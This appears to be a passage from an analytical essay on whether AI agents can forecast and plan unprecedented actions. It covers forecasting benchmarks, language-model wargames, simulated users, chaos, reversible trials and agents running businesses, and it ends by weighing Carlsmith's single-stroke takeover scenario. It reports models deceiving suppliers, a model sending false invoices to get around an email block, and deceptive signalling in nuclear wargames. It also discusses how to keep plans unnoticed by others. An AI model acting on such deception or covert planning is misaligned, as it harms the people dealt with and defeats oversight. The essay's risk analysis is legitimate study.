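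Agents that search thus do about as well as expert teams on ordinary questions. A typical question, according to Metaculus, is how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and search can find years of earlier delivery figures.

### Forecasting the effect of a choice

These tests measure how well a model predicts what will happen, whereas a planner needs to know what would happen if it acted. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* illustrates the difference with a question to Claude Opus 5 about a law to pause the training of advanced AI. The model's estimate of the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage was 62 per cent if the law passed and 8 per cent if it didn't. The estimate was higher with the law because the model's reasoning was that Congress would pass it only after a severe shock, which would probably also bring the damage, not that the law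 would cause disasters. The flood records that seemed to show that releasing water causes floods were misleading in the same way.

FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, changes the question by asking the forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to predict the outcome of each option separately. The company judged that this works by reading the forecaster's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

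Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, ran such a test in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They saved a game, changed one thing, played on, and scored the models' forecasts against the result. In one trial, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic and told the models. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 with a hypothetical that changed nothing. With the real change, it rose to 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent. Even so, all nine models tested did better on average when they took the change into account than when they ignored it. The experiment was a small pilot, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought AI worse than top superforecasters at questions of the form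 "if this happens, what follows?"

### Choosing the comparable cases

For a plan without precedent, an agent can search for similar cases and use their *base rate*, the share in which the outcome occurred. Suppose it finds 400 large storms at dams around the country, 8 of which caused floods, and 30 storms at dams with another dam upstream, 3 of which did. The base rates are 2 and 10 per cent. Both are accurate, but only the second is high enough to favour lowering the water level rather than holding it. The agent has to judge whether the upstream dam makes the second group the better comparison.

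A closer match usually leaves fewer cases, which makes the estimated rate less certain. Three floods in 30 storms are compatible with a true flood rate from about 2 to 27 per cent. If the agent counts only storms larger than any on record, it has no cases.

Models can mention a relevant precedent and still give it too little weight. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studies quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them, such as epidemics and hyperinflation. On measles outbreaks, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 16 to 20 weeks ahead, because the upper end of their forecast range was too high. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation, but it still extended the trend and gave a figure about seven million times too high.

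In the Freeciv version of this experiment, the problem appeared only when Merrill and colleagues scored the whole range of a forecast. When they scored yes-or-no answers instead, more capable models did better. An agent can therefore rank highly on yes-or-no questions and still give a scenario model badly wrong ranges.

One reply is that human planners face the same limit. An engineer preparing for a record flood also has to decide which past floods resemble it, and cannot look up the answer. People may be no better at this. When ten members of the public forecast Freeciv games, their combined forecast did no better than one that spread its probability evenly, though ten untrained people are a weak standard. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the seven Millennium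 Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of the year.

The reply works against anyone who demands a proven set of comparable cases, since people have carried out unprecedented plans without one. But it doesn't show that agents judge similarity as well as experts do, because the tests in which agents match experts mostly involve events with many precedents. An engineer can also call the upstream company and ask about its plans, while an agent that only searches will find the company's published rules for releasing water and must then judge whether the company will follow them. Expert forecasters who reviewed agents' reasoning for *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* found that the agents' strategic reasoning failed most often in judging leaders' incentives and whether leaders would do what they had said.

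## Running wargames and simulating people

The managers of the company upstream of the reservoir decide whether to release water during the storm. An agent can try to predict such a decision by simulating the people who will make it. In a *wargame*, players represent the sides in a conflict or crisis and choose moves, and a referee decides what the moves achieve. A language model can act as a player or as the referee.

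Putting a model in a wargame as a player shows how the model behaves under pressure, but an agent can also run a wargame to choose its own plan. It proposes several plans, has a model play the opponent's response to each, works out each result, and picks the plan with the best outcome. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a simple version for negotiation. The agent drafts several messages and, for each one, writes out the rest of the talks, speaking for both sides, until the two sides reach a deal or fail to. It then chooses which message to send.

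Most published studies test models as players. An agent that runs a wargame also has a model play the opponent, so these studies indicate how that simulated opponent would act. They don't show whether the real opponent would act the same way, or whether consulting the simulated one leads to better plans.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the most detailed recent study of this kind, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced a public signal and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

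The models chose from 30 actions described in words. For scoring, Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Using a nuclear weapon on the battlefield scored 450.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
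| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

The wins and losses leave out the games in which a model played itself.

Separating signals from actions revealed deliberate deception. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions went further than it had signalled.

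At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear threats, for which the figure is the same. The rules encouraged escalation, since territory went to whichever side escalated further, and according to the briefing for one scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the game's random accidents escalated it.

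The forecast scores make the models look more accurate than they were, because the numbers for conventional actions lie close together. A model that predicted border incursions (50) when the opponent launched an all-out conventional war (100) was within 50 points. The worst misses came near deadlines. In one game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns threatening stronger action than it took. On turn 19, Gemini cited that record and predicted a maximum conventional effort (100). GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes (725), which an accident raised to all-out war. Gemini had correctly identified a pattern, but it held only while there was time left. Similarly, the chess programs matched every random game that ended before the tie-break.

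Every opponent in these games was also a language model, so the scores measure how well models predict one another rather than how well they predict people.

### People against a simulated Russia

In a November 2025 wargame at George Mason University, fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries played against a Russia run by an off-the-shelf "ChatGPT 4.0" (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway holds the economic rights. Each turn, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, then make a single national decision.

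The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia recognised the model's use of gradual, deniable pressure. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped Arctic crude oil exports and staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression.

However, the reviewers found the simulated Russia too orderly. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted to humiliation, and its operations never suffered from broken supply lines or garbled orders. It also made factual errors, justifying a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a 1974 maritime convention that provides for no such zone and offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland.

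Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and his models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an agent designing its own wargame can make the opponent cautious or reckless through its choice of rules. The agent can't tell from the game which version is closer to the real opponent. The reviewers at George Mason could judge only whether the behaviour was plausible, because there was no real crisis to compare it with.

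The earlier *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare models with people. It gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had models simulate teams facing the same crisis. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10, and the newer GPT-4o chose 9. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they did. These models are long out of date, but the same insensitivity to character would be a serious failure in a current model, because an agent that simulates an opponent needs the opponent's character to affect the opponent's moves.

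### Small changes to the prompt and the referee

Current models can also react strongly to a prompt detail unrelated to the opponent. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

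Adding 13 points back would not correct for this, because the sentence also changed which fact influenced the answer most. Without the sentence, the probability of winning had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. If a planner were testing whether stronger defences would deter an attack, simulated leaders who had read the sentence would respond less to their reduced chance of winning, and the defences would look less useful. Chupilkin did not test human leaders, so the experiment doesn't show which version of the simulated leader is more realistic.

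An AI referee may also rule differently when a game is repeated. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI referees rule twice on the same 378 moves with the dice rolls fixed. The second ruling changed the outcome of 3 to 6 per cent of moves when the referee adjusted odds given in a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the odds freely. If a plan depends on ten such rulings and the changes are independent, at least one ruling would change in about 40 per cent of repeats at a 5 per cent rate, and in about 80 per cent at a 15 per cent rate. An agent should therefore repeat each game several times before comparing plans. Repetition won't correct a referee that is consistently wrong, and Epstein didn't measure whether the rulings were accurate.

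### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Researchers can check simulated people more directly in everyday settings, where real people are available. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers dealing with an AI customer-service agent, then had 31 language models play the same customers. They combined six measures of resemblance into a score out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

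The scores behind the average varied widely. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88 for how it reacted to the agent's errors but only 45 for how it communicated. In general, the simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and adapted without complaining when the agent made a mistake. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better. The same fault would be dangerous in the reservoir case, because the simulated residents would evacuate on time when real residents might not.

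Better prompts may not be enough to fix this. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model playing someone using a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Its developers tried several prompts, including one with examples of real messages, but a classifier given one real and one simulated session could still identify the simulated one at least 85 per cent of the time. Changing the model's weights closed the gap.

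Simulated people can also write like real people without fully behaving like them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), examples of human messages made simulated players of a board game write much more like real players. The simulation reproduced some of the patterns in people's conversations with an AI assistant, but not the one associated with thinking aloud.

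When simulating surveys, a simulator can also be right about a group but wrong about its members. Suppose 70 of 100 households leave after an evacuation order. A simulator that picks 70 households at random gets the total exactly right, but is right about each household only 58 per cent of the time. It would help to plan traffic but not to decide which households to visit. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes the general point about *digital twins*, models that imitate particular people using interviews or past answers. Predicting withheld answers does not prove that a twin can replace its human in a new study. Data from real people can correct the twins' average error, but can't supply information about individuals that the twins' answers lack.

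Companies already use simulated people to compare plans. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, describe twelve such cases and present the results as hypotheses to test on people. In one, a firm wanted to know which contract changes would persuade clients to sign. Simulated clients with detailed profiles accepted changes to both payment and liability terms 17.25 percentage points more often than changes to liability alone. Without the profiles, they accepted the combined changes 15.5 points less often than the liability changes alone. The prompts for the two versions were also assembled differently, so the profiles may not fully explain the reversal. Either way, the firm's choice would have depended on how the simulation was set up.

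### Plans tried on people after simulation

The strongest test of a simulated person is whether a plan improved in simulation also works better on real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small AI assistant in conversation with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results.

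One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person. Training with it raised the assistant's scores in simulation, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The other simulated user was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. People preferred the assistant trained with this second simulated user 58.1 per cent of the time.

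In a separate benchmark test, adding personalities to the role-playing model helped but did not close the gap. A larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, but a larger simulator fitted to human messages produced better assistants. Simulated people can therefore improve how assistants behave towards real people, if the simulation draws on enough records of what people do. However, these users wanted the assistant to succeed, unlike an opponent in a wargame.

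Simulated contests have produced strategies that beat people in games with fixed rules. Lamparth and colleagues list programs that play Go and poker better than humans. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a good reason why this can work without an accurate model of people. If u(x, y) is the planner's result when it uses strategy x and the opponent uses y, the planner can choose x to achieve

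max over x of the minimum over y of u(x, y)

That strategy guarantees at least this result against any opponent, so a human who plays badly can only make the planner's result better.

The guarantee is much less useful where both sides can gain or lose together, as in a negotiation or a nuclear crisis, because the worst case may be disastrous whatever the planner does. The planner then has to know how people behave. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes an early example, a negotiator that made the offers game theory prescribed for two perfectly rational sides. After studying negotiations between people, the researchers concluded that people would have rejected those offers. The negotiator they tested against people, KBAgent, instead used records of past human negotiations to model its opponents.

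The board game Diplomacy lies between these cases because its players must both cooperate and deceive. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2022 system that combined a language model with reinforcement learning and played the game at human level. But the game has fixed rules, and people had already played it many times.

### Why people are the hardest case

A planner and its simulated opponent often run on the same model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Payne's games show how this could mislead a planner. In a crisis that tested an alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond talk of nuclear weapons. When it faced Claude in the same crisis, the game ended after 19 turns, having reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base. GPT-5.2 would have expected a stalemate if it had rehearsed against a copy of itself. Each result comes from a single game, but the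 models' reasoning also supports this concern. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to poor self-calibration, whereas Payne reads it as a deliberate strategy that GPT-5.2 could not anticipate because it valued restraint itself.

Using several models helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The figure for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasts have equally large errors and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the forecasts multiplies the typical error by

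√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the correlation between forecast errors is ρ = 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the error by 8 per cent and averaging a hundred reduces it by 12 per cent. With ρ = 0.2, the reductions are 32 and 54 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. This was more common for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so progress in AI may not remove the problem. However, both studies tested answers to questions, and Payne's three models behaved very differently as national leaders. A planner that tried its plan against all three would at least get a wider range of responses than from one.

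Unlike water, people also react to the plan itself. In the reservoir spreadsheet, lowering the water level is the better choice if the chance of an upstream release is above about 19 per cent. Suppose the company releases water in 30 per cent of storms when it knows the reservoir below has room, but in only 10 per cent when it knows the reservoir is full. The table gives the average cost of each option in millions of dollars.

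| Chance of a release | Hold the water | Lower the water |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 30 per cent | 6.1 | 5.5 |

If past operators always lowered the water, the records will contain releases in 30 per cent of storms. An agent that treats this rate as fixed will compare a cost of 6.1 for holding the water with 5.5 for lowering it, and will lower it. But if the agent held the water and the company knew, the rate would fall to 10 per cent and the cost of holding to 4.7. The agent therefore has to predict how the company will respond to each option, and the company may also try to predict the agent. GPT-5.2's opponents in the deadline games lost because they relied on its past behaviour after its situation had changed.

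Finally, an agent has no records to check a simulation against when it simulates how a government or company would behave in a crisis that has never happened. By contrast, it can test a flow model by opening a gate on a calm day. Zhou and colleagues needed hundreds of people to discover that simulated customers were too cooperative, and Suh and colleagues needed a large collection of real conversations to build a simulated user that worked. For a new crisis, an agent might interview the people involved or watch them in smaller crises, but they may not know what they would do, and an opponent has reason to mislead it.

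### Finding weak points

A wargame can still expose a weak point in a plan, even if the simulated opponent doesn't choose each response about as often as the real one would. The simulation needs to produce only one response that the real opponent could make and that would defeat the plan. The planner can then examine that response directly and change the plan, even if nobody knows how likely the response is. The frequencies do need to match if the agent wants to show that a plan will probably work.

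Human staffs use wargames this way. Epstein cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the reasoning behind players' decisions is more valuable than the decisions themselves. The George Mason game was useful in this respect even though its simulated Russia was unconvincing. When the model invented a legal basis for Russia's presence, the allies had to work out how to challenge a false but plausible claim. Its response to the boarding divided the allies between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the argument in public. Real officials had both disagreements, and a plan that assumed allied unity would have had to account for them.

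Software can search for weak points in a similar way. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs language-model agents that write military plans with a simulated adversary that attacks those plans. The adversary predicts where the most important units will go and redirects its fire. It suppressed the plans' forces 31.8 per cent more than an opponent following fixed rules did, so it was a harder test. The whole system raised mission success by 19.4 per cent over a language model that wrote each plan in one step. That gain may come from the team of planning agents, because the paper uses the adversary mainly to test plans. All the tests took place in simulation, with no human opponents.

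Human staffs also share assumptions with the colleagues who play their enemies, and they too lack records of unprecedented crises. But human forecasters' errors are less correlated than models' errors, which suggests that a varied group of people would notice more than several copies of a model would. An agent can get some of that variety by asking people to play the opponent, if it has time and can reveal the plan to them.

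Finding a weak point helps only if the planner acts on it. In another of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike". Gemini then predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a nuclear threat, but GPT-5.2 prepared a full strategic strike, and an accident turned the preparation into an actual strike.

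## Acting on a plan when the simulator may be wrong

An agent can carry out its whole plan without checking the results, or it can check the result of each action and replan when something unexpected happens. A fixed plan works only if the forecast was right at every step that mattered. An agent that replans can start with a worse forecast, provided it notices mistakes while it can still recover from them.

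### Stopping at the first wrong prediction

The ARC-AGI-3 agent that Rodionov described in May 2026 used a program called the plan executor to test its simulator while playing the game. The agent gave the executor a sequence of moves to run in both the simulator and the real game. After each move, the executor waited for any animation to finish, then compared the predicted screen with the real one. If they differed, it stopped and saved the evidence so that the agent could repair its simulator. It also stopped when the agent won or lost the level.

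The agent also had direct access to the game, so it could bypass the executor. Only the prompt discouraged this, with instructions to use the executor as early as possible and to fix any mismatch before continuing.

Checking matters because small error rates add up, as they did when models miscounted squares in a corridor. If a simulator gets each step wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, a forecast of n steps is right throughout with probability

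(1 − e)^n

At 99 per cent accuracy, that gives 37 per cent for 100 steps and less than 1 per cent for 500.

If the agent checks every step and can recover from some wrong predictions, the plan succeeds with probability (1 − e × f)^n, where f is the share of wrong predictions that lead to irreversible harm. This formula ignores the time and resources that repairs take. The table applies it to 100 steps at 99 per cent accuracy.

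| Share of errors that the agent can't undo | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10 per cent | 90% |
| 50 per cent | 61% |
| All | 37% |

In the last row, checking gains nothing, because the agent discovers each fatal mistake by making it.

Real errors are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. A missing rule causes no errors until the plan reaches the situation the rule governs, and then it causes one every time. An agent that can continue after the first error and repair the rule will do better than the formula predicts. Many errors also don't affect the outcome, although Rodionov's executor would stop for a single mispredicted cell in a corner of the screen.

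Outside a game, stopping at every mismatch is impractical because measurements are noisy. Suppose the reservoir agent's gauge has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the agent stops whenever the reading is more than 1 centimetre from the forecast, it will stop at 32 per cent of checks even when the forecast is perfect. A limit of 3 centimetres reduces these false alarms to 0.3 per cent of checks, but the agent will then be slower to detect real errors, because a forecast that is 2 centimetres out will trigger a stop at only 16 per cent of checks.

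Stopping must also be safe, and a reservoir keeps filling while the operator thinks.

### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Some forecasts fail quickly no matter how good the simulator is. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos limits the skill of any planner, however intelligent. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome completely. His example is a simplified pinball table where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are at least 5 centimetres.

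Suppose two launches differ sideways by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is curved, the balls strike it at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R × d apart, which is five times the original distance. After N bounces, the difference is at least

5^N × d

If d is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the centre of a disk that the other misses.

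More accurate instruments extend predictions surprisingly little. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a planner can predict about three bounces, and making the launcher a million times more accurate extends this only to about twelve. Quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, because setting the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

Heninger's own description of professional pinball undermines his conclusion that a planner who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. Professionals catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. They avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic, so they don't need to predict twelve bounces. The limit he calculates on prediction is therefore weak evidence of how high a player can score.

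Critics of the essay add that fast correction can replace long prediction. If a device could correct the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre before each correction, however long the game lasted. Engineers control the unstable plasma in experimental fusion reactors similarly, with systems that react quickly and predict only a short way ahead. Chaos also affects human planners as much as artificial ones, so it cannot show that agents in particular can't make unprecedented plans.

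A good planner rules out plans that depend on unpredictable details and looks for one that works however those details turn out. The reservoir operator can't know which day next month a storm will arrive, but can keep enough room for a storm on any day, although this means a month of lost supply.

Correction is not always possible, because it requires time to act between bounces and an opponent may deliberately make the situation less predictable. Heninger mentions that some pinball ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and guesses that the designers wanted to bring the chaos back. A rival in a crisis has a stronger motive than a pinball designer to make events unpredictable.

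### Small reversible trials

An agent can also replace a forecast with an experiment. For example, an agent operating a dam can open one gate slightly, measure the flow and close it again, instead of predicting how the river will respond to a full release. The result comes from the real system, so it reflects rules that the simulator lacks.

Trials take time, and other people may notice them. The table applies the 3/N rule, used above for testing simulators, and assumes one trial a day and a 2 per cent chance that somebody notices any given trial.

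| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Time needed | Chance that nobody has noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1 month | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 3 months | 13% |
| 300 | 1% | 10 months | 0.2% |

An agent planning something that others would stop will find it hard to test its steps well and still keep them secret. A reservoir operator doesn't have this problem, because they would normally warn people downstream anyway.

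Some actions have no reversible version. A government can't withdraw a threat after its rival has reacted to it, and a surprise works only once. A small trial can also differ from the real action in the way that matters most. For example, testing a floodgate on a calm day doesn't show how it will perform in a flood.

### Fallbacks

A plan with fallbacks needs a less accurate forecast because the agent prepares for more than one outcome. If the main plan works 70 per cent of the time and an independent backup also works 70 per cent of the time, at least one will work in 91 per cent of cases. But backups often fail for the same reason as the main plan. For example, two floodgates with separate motors may share a power line. If the backup works in only 20 per cent of the cases where the main plan has failed, at least one will work in 76 per cent of cases.

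Preparing a fallback uses resources even if the agent never needs it, and preparations such as moving buses into a valley are easy to see. The agent also needs enough warning to switch. In the earlier example, the reservoir would fill in 9.3 hours. If the fallback is to evacuate the valley and that takes six hours, the agent has to abandon its main plan within 3.3 hours, perhaps before it is clear that the plan is failing. The agent therefore still needs a forecast, but only one good enough to recognise failure in time.

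An irreversible first attempt can make the backup plan useless. If a dam breaks under one water-release schedule, a second schedule won't help. If a deception fails, the backup plan has to work against a target who is now on guard.

### Adapting what others have done

When a first attempt can't be undone, other people's attempts may still provide evidence. An engineer facing a record flood can copy how operators of other dams opened gates, warned residents and cleared debris. Copying is often the quickest substitute for predicting the outcome, and it draws little attention because each step looks ordinary.

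The agent still has to predict whether the differences between the old case and the new one matter. It must also judge how the parts of the plan will work together, since they may never have been combined before. If it can try the adapted plan on a small scale, it can check both. Otherwise it depends on its judgement of similarity, which is a weak point of current forecasting agents. Opponents can also read the same histories and may have prepared for whatever worked last time.

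### How long agents stay on course

All these methods require an agent to keep track of a plan, notice when it is failing and change course. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures part of this ability with its *time horizon*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that this is how long people, rather than the AI system, take to do software tasks that the system completes with 50 per cent probability. METR's original measurements showed the horizon doubling every four months. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

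A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most plans that allow only one attempt. Suppose a model had a 24-hour horizon and the chance of failure were the same for every hour of a task. It would have a 90 per cent chance of completing tasks of about 3.6 hours, and a 99 per cent chance only for tasks of about 21 minutes. These figures are rough because failure rates are unlikely to be constant. The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that differences between the people who set the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

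Checkable answers also make replanning easier, because the agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong. METR found models weaker on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent carrying out a long plan in the world has to make similar judgements about its own progress.

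Results from ordinary work are lower too. OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with METR-style estimates at an 80 per cent success rate, and finds the estimates 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Those estimates are extrapolations from a general index of AI capability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, so the true gap could be smaller. When the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

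In a test of changing duties, 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days while following an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and that 13 models completed fewer than 20 per cent. At Fable's rate, an agent would complete five independent days in a row only 16 per cent of the time, though in most jobs one day's mistakes can be corrected the next.

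### Agents in business

Running a business takes longer and gives the agent more chances to recover. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine. Every model had runs that went off course when it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which models rarely recovered. The failures did not cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the cause.

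Newer models do much better. In the successor test, each model starts with $500 and trades for one simulated year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists an average final balance of about $15,500 over five runs for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the newer models' methods would be risky outside a simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier might sue or stop delivering, and a high balance in the simulation doesn't show that an agent could cope with that.

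Andon Labs then tested models with real customers. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a web browser and email, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
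| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending little. It interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable found buyers for building-permit reports and funeral programmes but spent more on advertising than it earned. The losses are weak evidence of poor planning, because 77 hours is a short time to make a new business profitable and the comparison favoured caution. They are better evidence that small trials limit the money lost to bad forecasts. Together, the 15 businesses lost $2,742 out of $15,000, before the cost of running the models.

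An agent can notice that a plan has failed and still replace it with a worse one, or with nothing. In an earlier experiment, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. This got around the block, but Qwen did not account for how the recipients would respond. Muse stopped acting and slept for more than 40 hours.

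Reports on shops run by AI agents are mixed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports favourably on a Stockholm café after two weeks, whereas Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Slashdot also mentions an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after journalists manipulated it into giving away its stock. Neither shop was compared with a similar one run by people, so location or novelty may explain much of the difference. The vending machine failed because people behaved in ways its operator had not prepared for, and such behaviour is the hardest thing to simulate.

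### Which plans still need accurate foresight

Most unprecedented, high-stakes plans contain familiar parts and steps that the agent can test or reverse. The objection's first premise, that such plans leave their maker nothing to copy and no chance to rehearse, is therefore false as a general claim. The agent can also delay the irreversible step and use what it learns in the meantime to improve its forecast. For example, a reservoir operator can start with small releases before knowing how the storm will end.

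When the decisive step of a plan can't be undone or rehearsed, the agent needs a good enough forecast before it commits, because no later observation can correct the forecast behind that step. A physics engine may supply that forecast if the outcome depends only on known physical laws, as in landing a probe on a distant moon, but the agent has no comparable source if the outcome depends on how people react.

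An emergency currency reform is an example. The government can't rehearse it in public, because savers would move their money in advance, and can't easily undo it once savers have lost confidence. Its success depends on how they respond. An attempt to take over the world in a single stroke, the extreme version of Carlsmith's case, has the same features. Both plans have some precedent, since other governments have reformed their currencies and other groups have seized power. These precedents can help predict how parts of a plan will go, but they can't establish how today's savers or defenders will respond.

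The premise is true only when the margin for error is small and every acceptable route to the goal includes an irreversible step. A planner with a large enough advantage can succeed whatever the others do, so a crude forecast is enough. A planner may also be able to reach the same goal through reversible steps, though this is slower and gives others more chances to notice.

We can learn little about such cases from tests of long-running agents. The agents that ran businesses depended on how people reacted, but each could lose a few hundred dollars and try something else.
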